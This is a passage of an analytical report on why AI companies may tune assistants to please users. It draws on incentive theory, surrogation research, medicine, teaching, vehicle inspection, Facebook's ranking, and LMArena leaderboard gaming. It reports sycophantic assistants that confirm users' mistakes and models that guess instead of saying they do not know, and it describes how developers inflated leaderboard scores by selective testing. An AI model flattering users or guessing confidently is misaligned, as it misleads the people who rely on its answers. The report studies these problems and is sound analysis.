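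Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from other industries that fits their theory. In fast food, managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit, whereas franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales. According to the theory, this is because franchisees benefit if the restaurant becomes more valuable, so they have a reason to look after it, while a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it.

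There is no comparable evidence on AI companies. OpenAI's dashboards and its praise for daily user numbers could both have rewarded satisfaction, but nobody outside the company can tell how strongly.

### When the measure replaces the goal

The team in this model knows that satisfaction and accuracy differ, but people can also start to treat a measure of a goal as the goal itself, which researchers call surrogation. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (Harris and Tayler, 2019) gives the example of a company that wants to delight its customers and tracks its progress with surveys. Employees start to think their job is to raise the survey score, so they pester customers for a perfect 10, which can raise the score while annoying the customers.

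Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. People paid on a single measure of a company's strategic goal showed more surrogation than people paid on several measures of it. Participants also kept favoring the measure after the incentive was removed, so money wasn't their only reason for favoring it.

Choi and colleagues attribute this to a mental shortcut in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A manager who wonders how well an assistant serves its users might look up its rating and treat that as the answer. Using several measures probably weakens the habit by reminding people that no single number fully measures the goal.

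In a follow-up experiment, the same team found that people were less prone to treat the measure as the strategy itself when they had helped choose the strategy, but not when they had only discussed it. This suggests that a presentation about honesty may have little effect on the engineers who tune an AI assistant. Giving them a say in what the assistant should be good at might do more.

*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) reports an experiment on how much incentives can change a decision. Eighty people recruited online each played the manager of a city water plant and chose among nine ways to treat the water more cheaply. All nine met the safety standard, but saving money could mean lower water quality. Half received fixed pay, and half received a bonus of 20 percent of the savings. The average choice on the nine-option scale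 was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus. Whether the city council was rigid or flexible about saving money made no significant difference.

Akinyele interprets the higher choices as surrogation, but the bonus paid people directly for making them. Participants may have knowingly sacrificed water quality for the money. The experiment is better evidence that people respond to incentives than that they confuse a measure with a goal.

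Harris and Tayler warn that people may surrogate as soon as they see a measure, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. If so, cutting bonuses would not fully protect an AI company whose staff watch return visits on a dashboard every day. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* links longer response times to less surrogation, which is some evidence that careful thought helps. But this is only a correlation, so making people slow down might not have the same effect.

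Adding measures helps only if a new one covers something the others don't. OpenAI had many measures when it evaluated HH, but none for sycophancy.

Surrogation is also hard to show from the outside. Executives who release a version with good ratings may have come to believe that approval is the same as quality, or they may know it isn't and still consider ratings the best evidence they have.

### Why is approval so much cheaper to measure?

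The number of users or conversations that an A/B test needs in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

Here *p* is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups, and δ is the difference the company wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The inputs in the following examples are hypothetical.

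Suppose a friendlier tone raises the share of users who return the next day from 50 to 51 percent. Detecting that increase in a trial takes 40,000 users in each group (16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01²). The company's software records return visits automatically, so nobody has to read the conversations. A product with 100 million users could run the trial on fewer than one in a thousand of them.

Now suppose the same change doubles the rate of serious errors, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of conversations. With an average rate of 0.15 percent, the formula gives about 24,000 conversations in each group. That is fewer than in the first test, but an expert has to check every one. At five minutes each, checking both groups takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

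A quick check would usually miss the problem. If the experts reviewed 1,000 conversations from each version, they should expect to find about one serious error from the old version and two from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. Managers would have solid evidence that more people come back but only a suspicion that the answers are worse. Yet in an assistant that handles 10 million conversations a day, the new version would make about 10,000 more serious errors than the old one.

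A company can reduce the cost by checking the conversations where errors are most likely. Detecting a rise in the rate of serious errors on medical questions from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,400 medical conversations in each group, or 200 expert hours. This check would miss errors on other subjects, but many companies that can't afford the larger check could afford this one.

An AI checker could reduce the cost much more. If it caught nearly all serious errors and wrongly flagged 1 percent of sound conversations, it would send experts fewer than 300 of 24,000 conversations, which they could review in about 24 hours.

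The weakness of this method is that the checker can miss errors. A checker similar to the assistant may accept the same plausible mistakes, particularly if it lacks reference answers, as the AI judge did in Shi and colleagues' reinforcement-learning trial. A company would still need experts to check some unflagged conversations, especially on subjects where errors are dangerous.

Measurement cost is a better excuse for a small business than for a leading developer. The small business may lack the experts and software to find rare errors. The developer has both, and as checking gets cheaper, cost alone becomes a less plausible explanation for why it doesn't know its error rate. Kerr's point about hypocrisy then becomes more relevant.

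### Would expert judgment do better?

Expert judgment, the obvious alternative to managing by numbers, can also be wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann asked researchers to predict the result of their experiment, and most were wrong. The experts in Ye and colleagues' survey disagreed about what counts as sycophancy. A company that let any tester veto a release on instinct would probably stop some harmful updates, but would also stop some good ones.

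Numbers can expose such mistakes and help a large company coordinate its staff. Harris and Tayler call metrics crucial for this reason, despite their warnings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, a reply to their article, goes further and blames managers for the failures that critics blame on metrics. It compares the critics to people "blaming speedometers for drunk driving." The comparison is fair when a manager ignores a good measure, but it fits satisfaction scores less well, because a speedometer shows the speed that matters, whereas a satisfaction score can rise as answers get worse.

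Better measures could solve part of the problem. *Customer Satisfaction Incentives*, a mathematical study of how firms should reward employees, concludes that the weight given to customer satisfaction should depend on how precisely the firm can measure it and how much employees focus on the short term. It recommends surveying former and potential customers as well as current ones. An AI company's former customers would include people who left after a wrong answer cost them money and whose complaints no longer show up in its ratings.

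*Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) recommends supplementing ratings with longer-term results when customers can't judge quality in the moment. A financial adviser, who might otherwise focus on making clients feel reassured, would also be judged on portfolio returns. The developer of a tax assistant could similarly ask users months later whether the tax office had corrected their filings.

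Waiting longer helps only if the company measures something other than approval. A company that tracked only ratings in the three-week chatbot trial could have concluded that the supportive version was the best of the three, and missed that people who used it were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

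## What happened in other fields judged by customer approval?

Customer approval has been a poor guide to quality in calculus teaching and vehicle inspection, although some of the measured effects are small. Facebook had similar problems when it ranked posts by how much people interacted with them. The evidence from medicine is mixed.

### Do satisfied patients get better care?

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, pays hospitals partly based on patient surveys. According to slides from UCLA, the surveys made up 30 percent of a hospital's performance score in the 2014 fiscal year. Some insurers also use surveys to set doctors' bonuses.

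*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) examined what later happened to satisfied patients. In a national survey, 51,946 adults rated how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time for them, and scored their overall care from 0 to 10. The team compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

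The most satisfied patients spent 8.8 percent more on health care the following year than the least satisfied. They were more likely to be hospitalized, though slightly less likely to visit an emergency room. Over an average of 3.9 years, their risk of dying was 26 percent higher, with a confidence interval of 5 to 53 percent. About 38 in every 1,000 patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly nine or ten deaths per 1,000.

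One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs they don't need, some of which do harm. But Fenton and colleagues did not measure unnecessary treatment, and their survey asked about listening and respect, not about whether patients got what they requested. Another possible explanation is that very sick people depend more on their doctors and rate them more highly. When the team left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the gap in the risk of dying grew to 44 percent, which counts against that explanation. But their list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer, so some gravely ill patients probably remained.

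In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) argued that flaws in the method could have produced the result. Other studies link satisfaction to better care. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites research in which patients happier with their hospital care and discharge planning were less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Medicare paid $2,698 less for major surgery at hospitals with higher ratings, largely because patients needed less care afterward.

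Both sets of findings could be true. A nurse who clearly explains a patient's medicines may please the patient and keep them out of the hospital. A doctor who orders a needless scan may also please the patient but expose them to risk. None of these studies randomly assigned patients to more pleasing doctors, so they can't isolate the effect of satisfaction itself.

Medicare's hospital survey also asked how well staff had controlled patients' pain. Some doctors complained that this pressured them to prescribe opioids, and in 2016 the agency that runs Medicare decided to drop the pain questions from its payment formula. It acted on this concern while acknowledging that it knew of no studies linking the scores to opioid prescribing. OpenAI, by contrast, set aside its testers' suspicions about HH because the satisfaction measures looked good.

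### Do students give the best teachers the best ratings?

At most universities, students choose their own courses, so a professor's good results may simply reflect good students. The US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records on 10,534 Academy students to compare professors' ratings with how their students did in later courses.

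The main results come from introductory calculus. All the professors used the same syllabus and exams, and they divided the grading by question, so a lenient professor could not raise the grades of his own students. Every student then had to take more advanced courses that relied on calculus.

Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on calculus grades, λ₁, and on grades in the later courses, λ₂. They related the two by

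λ₂ = ρλ₁ + φ

Here ρ is the share of the first effect that carries over, and φ is whatever the professor taught that helped later but didn't show up in calculus grades. If everything students gained in calculus had lasted, ρ would be 1, but the estimate was −0.14.

Students gave higher ratings to professors who raised their calculus grades and lower ratings to those who improved their results in later courses. A professor's rank in ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with rank in calculus results and −0.31 with rank in later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

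Students of senior professors tended to do worse in calculus but better in later courses. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught more narrowly to the exam, which every professor saw in advance.

The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that professors who excel at raising current grades harm their students' later results, because the estimate of −0.14 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. There is better evidence that higher ratings go with worse later results, although the link was only weakly significant for three of the six survey questions. In Carrell and West's 2008 version, which covered all subjects, ratings were merely "poor predictors" of later achievement.

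Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar negative link at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Together, the two studies are good evidence that ratings can fail to identify the teachers whose students learn most. Neither team compared universities that reward high ratings with universities that don't, so neither measured how much the rewards change the way professors teach.

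### When customers want a false result

New York requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages, for a price fixed by the state. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

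The team analyzed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010. A garage's pass rate was 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. About 93 percent of cars passed, so the difference amounts to roughly one extra pass for every hundred failures.

Bennett and colleagues made two comparisons to check whether competition caused the leniency. First, some testing sites served only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. Second, the rules made it easier for mechanics to hide faults in cars built before 2001 by erasing the fault codes stored in the car's computer. For those cars, each additional competitor was associated with a rise of about 0.25 points in the pass rate, while the rate for newer cars barely changed.

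Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) argue in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that the effect was small in New York because there was already so much competition that one more garage made little difference. They studied more than 15 million inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may operate in each local market. When a new competitor entered, the chance that a car passed its full inspection at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

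The pass rate on the emissions part rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so companies rejected only half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where one company had previously had no rival. Air pollution readings also rose by about 20 percent after a competitor entered. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several companies, they found virtually no effect there either.

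The results from Chile give reason to doubt that competition will protect customers. Drivers there wanted a pass more than an honest test, and competition gave them more of what they wanted.

### Facebook counts comments

In January 2018, Facebook changed how its News Feed ranked posts to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that seeing more from friends and family would improve people's well-being, and he expected them to spend less time on the site. Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that users would eventually leave, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

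To measure success, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, then adjusted the points for how closely people were connected. Before those adjustments, an argument with 20 long comments was worth 600 points, six times as much as 100 likes. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

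Facebook researchers found that publishers and political parties were posting more outrage to get comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had grown from 50 to 80 percent. The researchers also found some benefits, since people considered posts from close connections more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had gotten worse.

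Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes, including an end to favoring posts that the company's software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Zuckerberg was willing to test it more widely but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score.

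Another fix seems to have done Facebook little harm. When the company stopped giving the angry emoji any weight, users saw less misinformation and violence and were as active as before, according to internal documents reported by Nieman Lab (2021). But the emoji's role is easy to exaggerate. The Cato Institute points out that the extra weight had applied to every emoji reaction, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry".

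Facebook denied that its ranking had caused political division, which it said had been growing for decades. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) gave the company's response to the newspaper's whole series. He denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and said that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. The documents support him in part, because Facebook paid for the research and adopted some of its recommendations. But in the case of reshares, the harm Zuckerberg worried about was a loss of engagement.

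Evidence from outside the company is mixed. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) concludes that the 2018 change removed many non-political posts by publishers and other organizations, while political posts probably survived because they start discussions. But *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news posts in six countries drew fewer comments and reactions than other news posts, and no more shares. Results varied widely between news outlets, so outrage may have helped some publishers and parties but not most. Without Facebook's detailed ranking data, outsiders can't tell how much of the anger the change caused.

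### How similar are AI assistants?

Approval is a better guide when customers can judge what they are getting, when errors appear quickly, and when the person giving the approval also suffers from the errors. The four cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Field | Can customers judge quality? | When do errors appear? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | They can judge how a doctor communicates, but often not whether they need a treatment | Sometimes years later | Patients, and whoever pays for unnecessary care |
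| Calculus teaching | They can judge a lecture, but not how useful it will be later | In later courses | Students |
| Vehicle inspection | They know whether they passed, but not whether the test was honest | Pollution builds up slowly, and nobody can trace it to one test | Mostly other people |
| Facebook | They can say whether they like their feed, but often not whether a post is true | Users noticed worse feeds within months, but wider effects may take longer | Users and the public |

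How informative a user's rating of an AI assistant is depends on what the user asks. A programmer can run a piece of code and see within minutes that it fails, and she loses her own time if it does, so her rating is very informative. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, like a patient, may never connect a later illness with the answer. When people ask who was right in a quarrel, part of the harm from a bad answer can fall on the other person, who can't rate the chatbot.

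AI assistants differ most from vehicle inspections in what customers want. A driver may be happy with a false pass even if she knows it is false, whereas most people who ask an assistant a factual question would be annoyed to learn the answer was wrong. Competition could therefore improve accuracy more for assistants than for inspections, as long as users find out about the errors. Assistants are more like inspections when people want support for a decision they have already made.

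Facebook is a close comparison in one respect: a single company's choice of weights affects what millions of people see. But Facebook's formula counted what people did, and within months the company's own surveys showed that they were dissatisfied. Similarly, the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said they wanted feeds that were even less like an engagement-maximizing feed than a random feed was. An AI company that tracks only return visits could repeat Facebook's mistake, and surveys would help less with wrong answers that users believe.

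Facebook's ranking also changed what publishers and politicians posted only after they learned what it rewarded. A developer that rewards approval in training changes the assistant's answers directly, so the same problem could develop faster. The developer can also look for the problem more easily. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice to compare two doctors, but a developer can put the same question to two versions of its assistant and check both answers before releasing either.

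## Do AI companies copy one another's tuning?

AI companies compete for users' approval on the same public leaderboard, and Meta once entered a version of its model made to appeal to the leaderboard's voters. There is much less evidence that companies tune their assistants to please users because their rivals do. The motive matters because a company that follows its customers should change its tuning when they stop rewarding agreement, while a company that follows its rivals may not notice the change.

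### Three routes to similarity

In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983 and reprinted in 2000, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explain why organizations in the same field grow so alike, a process they call institutional isomorphism. Organizations may give in to pressure from governments, cultural expectations or other organizations they depend on (coercive), copy others because they are unsure what to do (mimetic), or make similar choices because their managers share a professional background (normative). A practice can spread in these ways without working better than the alternatives.

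DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organizations would copy one another more when they don't understand how their methods produce results and when their goals are ambiguous. They also expected organizations to grow more alike when they hire managers with similar backgrounds. AI companies seem to fit this description. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it could not say exactly how a popular update had changed ChatGPT's answers, and people can disagree about what a "helpful" assistant does.

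Companies can also become similar through ordinary competition or by sensibly learning from one another. The table gives five possible reasons a developer would make its assistant friendlier soon after a rival does.

| Explanation | Why the developer follows its rival | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | It is losing users to the friendlier assistant | Users stop preferring friendliness |
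| Learning | The rival's results suggest that friendliness works | Better evidence that it doesn't |
| Mimetic | It doesn't know what a good assistant is like, and the rival looks successful | The rival changes course |
| Normative | Its managers learned in earlier jobs to build products this way | New managers or new professional standards |
| Coercive | Someone it depends on demands the change | The demand ends |

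Learning and imitation are the hardest to tell apart, because a company can treat other companies' choices as evidence. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) describes an information cascade, in which each newcomer judges a product's quality by how many others have already adopted it. Relying on that number can be reasonable for each newcomer and still mislead them all. If nine companies copied the first without checking its results, the next one sees ten adopters, even though only the first judged the product for itself.

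Haunschild (1996), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, separated some of these motives by studying which investment banks companies hired to advise on 539 acquisitions. Companies copied choices that were common, that certain kinds of company had made, or that seemed to have turned out well. Each pattern occurred independently of the others. Uncertainty made companies more likely to copy common choices, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts, but not more likely to copy successful ones. Companies copied successful choices only when the results were highly visible.

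Nobody has repeated Haunschild's analysis on AI companies, and choosing a bank is very different from training a model. If AI developers do behave like the firms in that analysis, they might copy a rival's personality settings more readily than its error rate, which outsiders rarely see.

### How votes become a ranking

The leaderboard began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project based largely at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LM Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents people from favoring a famous brand.

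*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives each model a score rather than ranking models by their share of wins, because a model that mostly faced weak opponents would win often without being especially good. The scores come from the formula that developers use to train reward models, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between two scores. Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

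Because the scores are uncertain, a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better. Suppose a model's score lies between 1,190 and 1,210. A second model between 1,205 and 1,225 might not be better, so it doesn't lower the first model's rank. A third model between 1,220 and 1,240 is clearly better, and if no others are, the first model ranks second.

Accuracy affects the ranking only through people's votes. Chiang and colleagues found that votes agreed well with expert judgments, so the ranking reflects quality to some extent. But *Style Over Substance* (2025), another study of how people rate AI answers, found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved the judgments of AI raters but made no significant difference to those of crowd-workers.

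### Competing for the top of the leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The companies could then publish the best score and withhold the rest.

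Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck:

E[max(score₁, …, score_N)] > E[score_k]

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

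A company can gain more when its versions differ, as real ones do. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models scoring between them. The typical gain is unclear because the paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Training on the leaderboard's data also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. A company's rank may therefore not reflect its model's general quality, although the experiment did not measure sycophancy.

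*The Leaderboard Illusion* has several authors who work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena defended the site's integrity in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and explained that large developers appear often because they tend to have several of the best models. Private testing was not entirely secret, since an earlier version of the *Chatbot Arena Policy* mentioned preview testing with developers. But developers still gain an advantage by publishing only the best of many scores.

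Meta's entry on the LMArena leaderboard shows most clearly what a company might do for a high rank. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta's "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

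LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and Meta had labeled its entry experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena then changed its policies and tested the unmodified model, which ranked below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a summary of a report by Wiggers, in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

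The episode is direct evidence that Meta tuned a model for approval, but it doesn't show that the tuning reduced accuracy. Meta did not release the tuned version to the public. A company can therefore please voters on a leaderboard without giving its customers the same assistant.

Other companies cared about the ranking too. OpenAI had seen a GPT-4o version trained heavily on user preferences rank unexpectedly high, and topping the leaderboard was one aim of Altman's "code red" memo in December 2025. Google took first place on November 14, 2024, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly produce two winners in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

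These companies were pursuing the same measure of approval, but they may not have been copying one another. A high rank attracts attention, so each company would have a commercial reason to want one even if it knew nothing about how its rivals trained their models. Imitation would be a better explanation if a company had pursued the ranking mainly because others did, without checking whether a higher rank brought it customers, but no public document shows this.

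### Correcting for style

The leaderboard's organizers have tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed when they adjusted for answer length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists.

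The adjustment adds a term for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[(ξ_A − ξ_B) + γ(z_A − z_B)]))

Here ξ is a model's score, z measures a feature such as length, and γ is how much voters seem to favor that feature. Suppose model A's answers are longer than B's, and the extra length is worth 0.25 in this formula. A will win about 56 percent of the time even if the two models' adjusted scores are equal, so the unadjusted ranking would place A above B.

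In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive, a hint that models were becoming more alike in manner. But Arena, as the site is now called, acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany better answers, in which case the adjustment would remove some real quality.

These corrections reduce the reward for a pleasing style, but they don't target agreement. A model could still win votes with a short, plain answer that confirms the user's mistake. To correct for that, the organizers would have to check answers against facts, which they can't do for many of the questions visitors ask.

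### Managers from consumer internet companies

AI developers have hired several senior people from companies whose business depended on users coming back often. Kevin Weil, who had led product teams at Twitter and Instagram, became OpenAI's chief product officer in 2024. Fidji Simo, who once ran the Facebook app, took charge of OpenAI's applications business in 2025. That year OpenAI also bought Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests, and gave its founder, the former Facebook engineer Vijaye Raji, a senior role in developing ChatGPT. Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger became Anthropic's chief product officer in 2024.

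This fits the normative route. People who have spent years improving a social network by testing small changes on its users may see the same method as simply good product management, and they may bring colleagues who share that view.

The dates complicate this explanation. OpenAI hired a company to measure ChatGPT's audience in early 2023, before Weil, Simo or Raji arrived, so it may have recruited them because it already wanted growth. Anthropic hired an Instagram founder to run its products but had been testing for sycophancy since 2022, so companies that hire leaders with similar backgrounds can evidently have different priorities.

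Researchers may carry habits between companies as much as managers do. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and developers across the industry have trained models on people's choices between answers. But the same research community discovered and publicized sycophancy, so its shared standards could lead companies toward or away from tuning for user satisfaction. To show that hiring changed how companies tune assistants, someone would need to compare release decisions before and after the new managers arrived, or ask the people who made those decisions.

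### Legal pressure against sycophancy

The evidence is clearest for the coercive route, but legal pressure pushes companies away from sycophancy. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release and to allow outside audits. Since rival companies received the same requests, complying would make their practices more alike.

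Unlike a letter, which is only a request, a lawsuit can cost a company money and force it to disclose records. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 and cited sycophancy as evidence of manipulation. The suit gives other developers a reason to examine their own assistants, and those worried about being sued might test for sycophancy even if their users never complained.

Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, are narrower. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar safety requirements and also makes companies remind users they know are minors to take breaks. It also lets people sue if a violation harms them.

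Neither law limits flattery or sets a standard of accuracy for everyday answers, so a company could obey both and still train its assistant on users' thumbs-up ratings. Both laws also exempt ordinary customer-service bots. California's legislators considered requiring companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but dropped the idea before passing the bill.

Legal pressure therefore can't explain why companies began tuning for satisfaction, though it could explain why some stop. Its effect so far is hard to measure. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because of public complaints, months before the attorneys general wrote their letter, and its later changes had several possible causes.

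Coercion can also come from investors who want growth. A developer that needs billions of dollars from them may have to show rising user numbers, and that could encourage it to keep its assistant agreeable. This is plausible, but showing that investors influenced tuning would require evidence from their communications with the companies.

### Do firms follow rivals into AI?

The best evidence that businesses respond to one another comes from experiments on whether they adopt AI at all. In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran one such experiment within a European Central Bank survey of 3,300 firms in 12 European Union countries. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* summarizes the results.

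Executives first estimated what share of similar firms in their own country, and in Germany, France and Italy, had invested in AI. Most guessed too low. The researchers then told a random half of them the real figures. The informed executives' firms planned to devote an average of 10.13 percent of their investment to AI over the next year, about a fifth more than the 8.33 percent planned by the rest.

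The effect was concentrated among firms that had most underestimated adoption in their own country. News about foreign firms made no apparent difference, even when those firms competed for the same customers. Firms that had overestimated their rivals' adoption generally did not cut their plans. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a similar response to domestic rivals in an experiment in Italy on robots and other advanced technology.

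Simple competition doesn't explain these results well, since a French rival can take a Belgian company's customers as easily as a Belgian one can. Learning about the technology doesn't fully explain them either, because Belgian companies should also be able to learn from a French factory's experience with AI. Executives may compare their companies mainly with those they consider peers, as imitation would suggest. But they could also reasonably think they can learn more from a domestic firm, because it faces the same laws, language and labor market.

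The experiment is good evidence that news about rivals can change investment plans. It measured planned rather than actual spending, and it did not cover which assistants the firms would choose or how they would configure them. A retailer that buys an assistant because its competitors have one might still insist on accurate answers. The experiment surveyed ordinary businesses, so it also provides no direct evidence of how AI developers respond to one another.

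Businesses that buy AI assistants can become more alike without paying attention to their rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi argue that AI tools spread common habits because they learn from many organizations and suggest what suits the average user. Their example is email software that completes "I hope" with "this finds you well". As more people accept the suggestion, their emails become more alike. Similarly, two banks that build on the same model may both end up with an assistant that agrees too readily, even though neither chose that behavior or copied the other.

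Researchers have only begun to test ideas like this on a large scale. *The Same New Story?*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, proposes using data on listed companies from 2015 to 2025 to test whether those that adopt more AI become more alike. It predicts that early adopters will become more distinctive and later ones will converge, but it reports no results.

### Signs of difference

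All 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison favored the user's initial leaning. Companies closely copying one another's tuning could explain this similarity, but so could training on similar text with similar methods.

The leading models differ greatly in other respects. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured how often models guess on questions they can't answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had guessed on 59 percent of such questions. In October the figure was 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large range.

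The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

A model with a higher rate doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers overall. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 10 of the other 20, for a rate of 50 percent. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60. Its rate is 20 percent, although it gave more wrong answers.

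The rate doesn't measure sycophancy either, because the test consists of factual questions that don't include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. A model could score very well by declining to answer when it lacks the facts, but still abandon a correct answer as soon as a user objects. It's also possible for a model that guesses constantly to keep its answers under pressure.

Guessing might be linked to satisfaction tuning, because users may prefer a confident answer to "I don't know". If so, the wide range suggests that companies weigh that preference differently. But differences in training data or in how developers reward uncertain answers could produce the same range. The figures are therefore good evidence that leading models differ in how they handle questions they can't answer, but weak evidence about whether companies copy one another's satisfaction tuning.

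Such differences would not by themselves refute the theory. Beckert (2010) argues that the pressures DiMaggio and Powell described can also make organizations less alike. For example, companion-chatbot laws may make companion apps more cautious without changing customer-service assistants. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because both similarity and difference would fit it.

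### Which routes have direct evidence?

Evidence of coercive pressure includes letters, laws and lawsuits that name AI companies or regulate their products, but there is little proof yet that these have changed how companies tune assistants. Evidence of normative pressure comes mostly from managers' careers, so its effect on tuning is inferred from how consumer internet companies work.

The case for imitation rests mainly on an analogy with how companies choose banks or decide whether to invest in AI. The leaderboard provides direct evidence that several developers sought the same kind of approval, but competition explains this at least as well as imitation does. Internal messages could settle the matter if they showed that a developer made its assistant more agreeable because a rival had, without any sign that its own users wanted the change.

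## Do written commitments to honesty govern what gets released?

OpenAI's published rules already prohibited its models from flattering users two weeks before the company released an update in April 2025 that did so. The rules have since influenced how the company trains and tests models, but it is unclear whether they have ever stopped a release.

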